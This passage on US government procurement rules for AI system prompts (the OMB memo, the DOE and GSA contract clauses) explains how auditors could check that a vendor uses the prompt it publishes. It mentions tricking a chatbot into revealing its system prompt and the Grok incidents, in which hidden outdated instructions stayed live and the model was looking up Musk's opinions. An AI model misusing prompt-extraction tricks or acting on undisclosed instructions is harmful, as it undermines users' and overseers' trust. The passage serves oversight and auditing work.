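Russell Vought (2025), director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or system, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. System prompts belong to an optional second tier, for agencies that decide they need more information. Vought singles out instructions on what the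 model should do when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. One criticism, published in Lawfare, is that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves.

The same tier covers companies that resell another developer's model. An agency can ask such a company what system prompts, filters or further training it has added. This is useful because several organisations may contribute to a government chatbot's prompt. The developer can write the core instructions, a reseller can add others, and the memo also mentions tools that let agencies add their own.

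Individual agencies then had to write these requirements into contracts. The clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires contractors to provide, if the government asks, "information sufficient to describe" any system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. A description can be accurate and still leave out what matters. A contractor could describe the second of the lines xAI blamed as "matches the tone of the conversation", and few officials would ask to see the wording. The clause also requires advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, safety policies and content moderation, but that list doesn't name system prompts.

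Contractors must also test for bias, using pairs of prompts where feasible. A tester might ask for the strongest criticism of one party's tax plan, then of the other's, and compare the answers. This can reveal a slant whether it comes from the system prompt or the weights.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared contracts, went further in a draft clause of June 2026. The clause would have barred contractors from embedding partisan or ideological judgements through methods including system prompts, training data and fine-tuning (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Contractors would also have had seven days to report a change after finding that it materially increased bias or weakened safeguards. Grok's outdated instructions were live for about 16 hours, so a similar incident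 could have ended well before the report was due.

GSA removed most of this language from the version it issued on 28 September. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models accurate and objective. GSA kept the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and unsolicited ideological content. The clause took effect on 19 October, and formal rulemaking is to follow.

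One of the GSA's requirements for AI contractors would help reveal behaviour that doesn't appear in any prompt. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that if a system retrieves documents or works in several steps, the contractor must make a summary of the recorded steps available to the government. A summary that included search queries would have shown that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions.

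### Checking that a published prompt is in use

Neither the budget office's memo nor the Department of Energy's clause sets out a way to check that a vendor uses the prompt it discloses. Outsiders can try to trick the chatbot into revealing its prompt. If it returns the published text word for word in several fresh conversations, that is fairly good evidence that the vendor uses that prompt, although the model might have memorised the text from the web during training. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the model may be paraphrasing or making things up.

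A second method is to give the published prompt to the same model through the API and compare its answers with the chatbot's. This would quickly have detected Grok's change in May, which affected even questions about baseball. It works less well for instructions that rarely affect answers. If a hidden instruction alters one answer in 200, a tester who compares 100 random questions has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of seeing no altered answers, and needs about 600 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The tester must then distinguish the altered answer from ordinary variation between runs. Testing a suspected topic takes far fewer questions, but only if the tester suspects the right one. Both setups also need the same tools, memory and search settings, because differences in these can change the answers too.

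The company is in a better position to provide evidence. After the July incident, Willison recommended that xAI's repository update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, because the manual process was "clearly not adequate for the job". Automatic updates would publish changes that someone might otherwise forget to publish, but they might not have revealed the outdated instructions, because those came from a separate part of the code. If the repository copied only the template files, it would have shown a correct template while the model received additional text.

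To detect that, the company would have to record the assembled prompt at the last step before it reaches the model. It couldn't publish these records in full, because they contain users' messages and memories. It could mask the personal content in a random sample and let an outside auditor compare the remaining text with the published templates. The auditor would also need some assurance that the sample came from the live system and that no later step added anything to the prompt.
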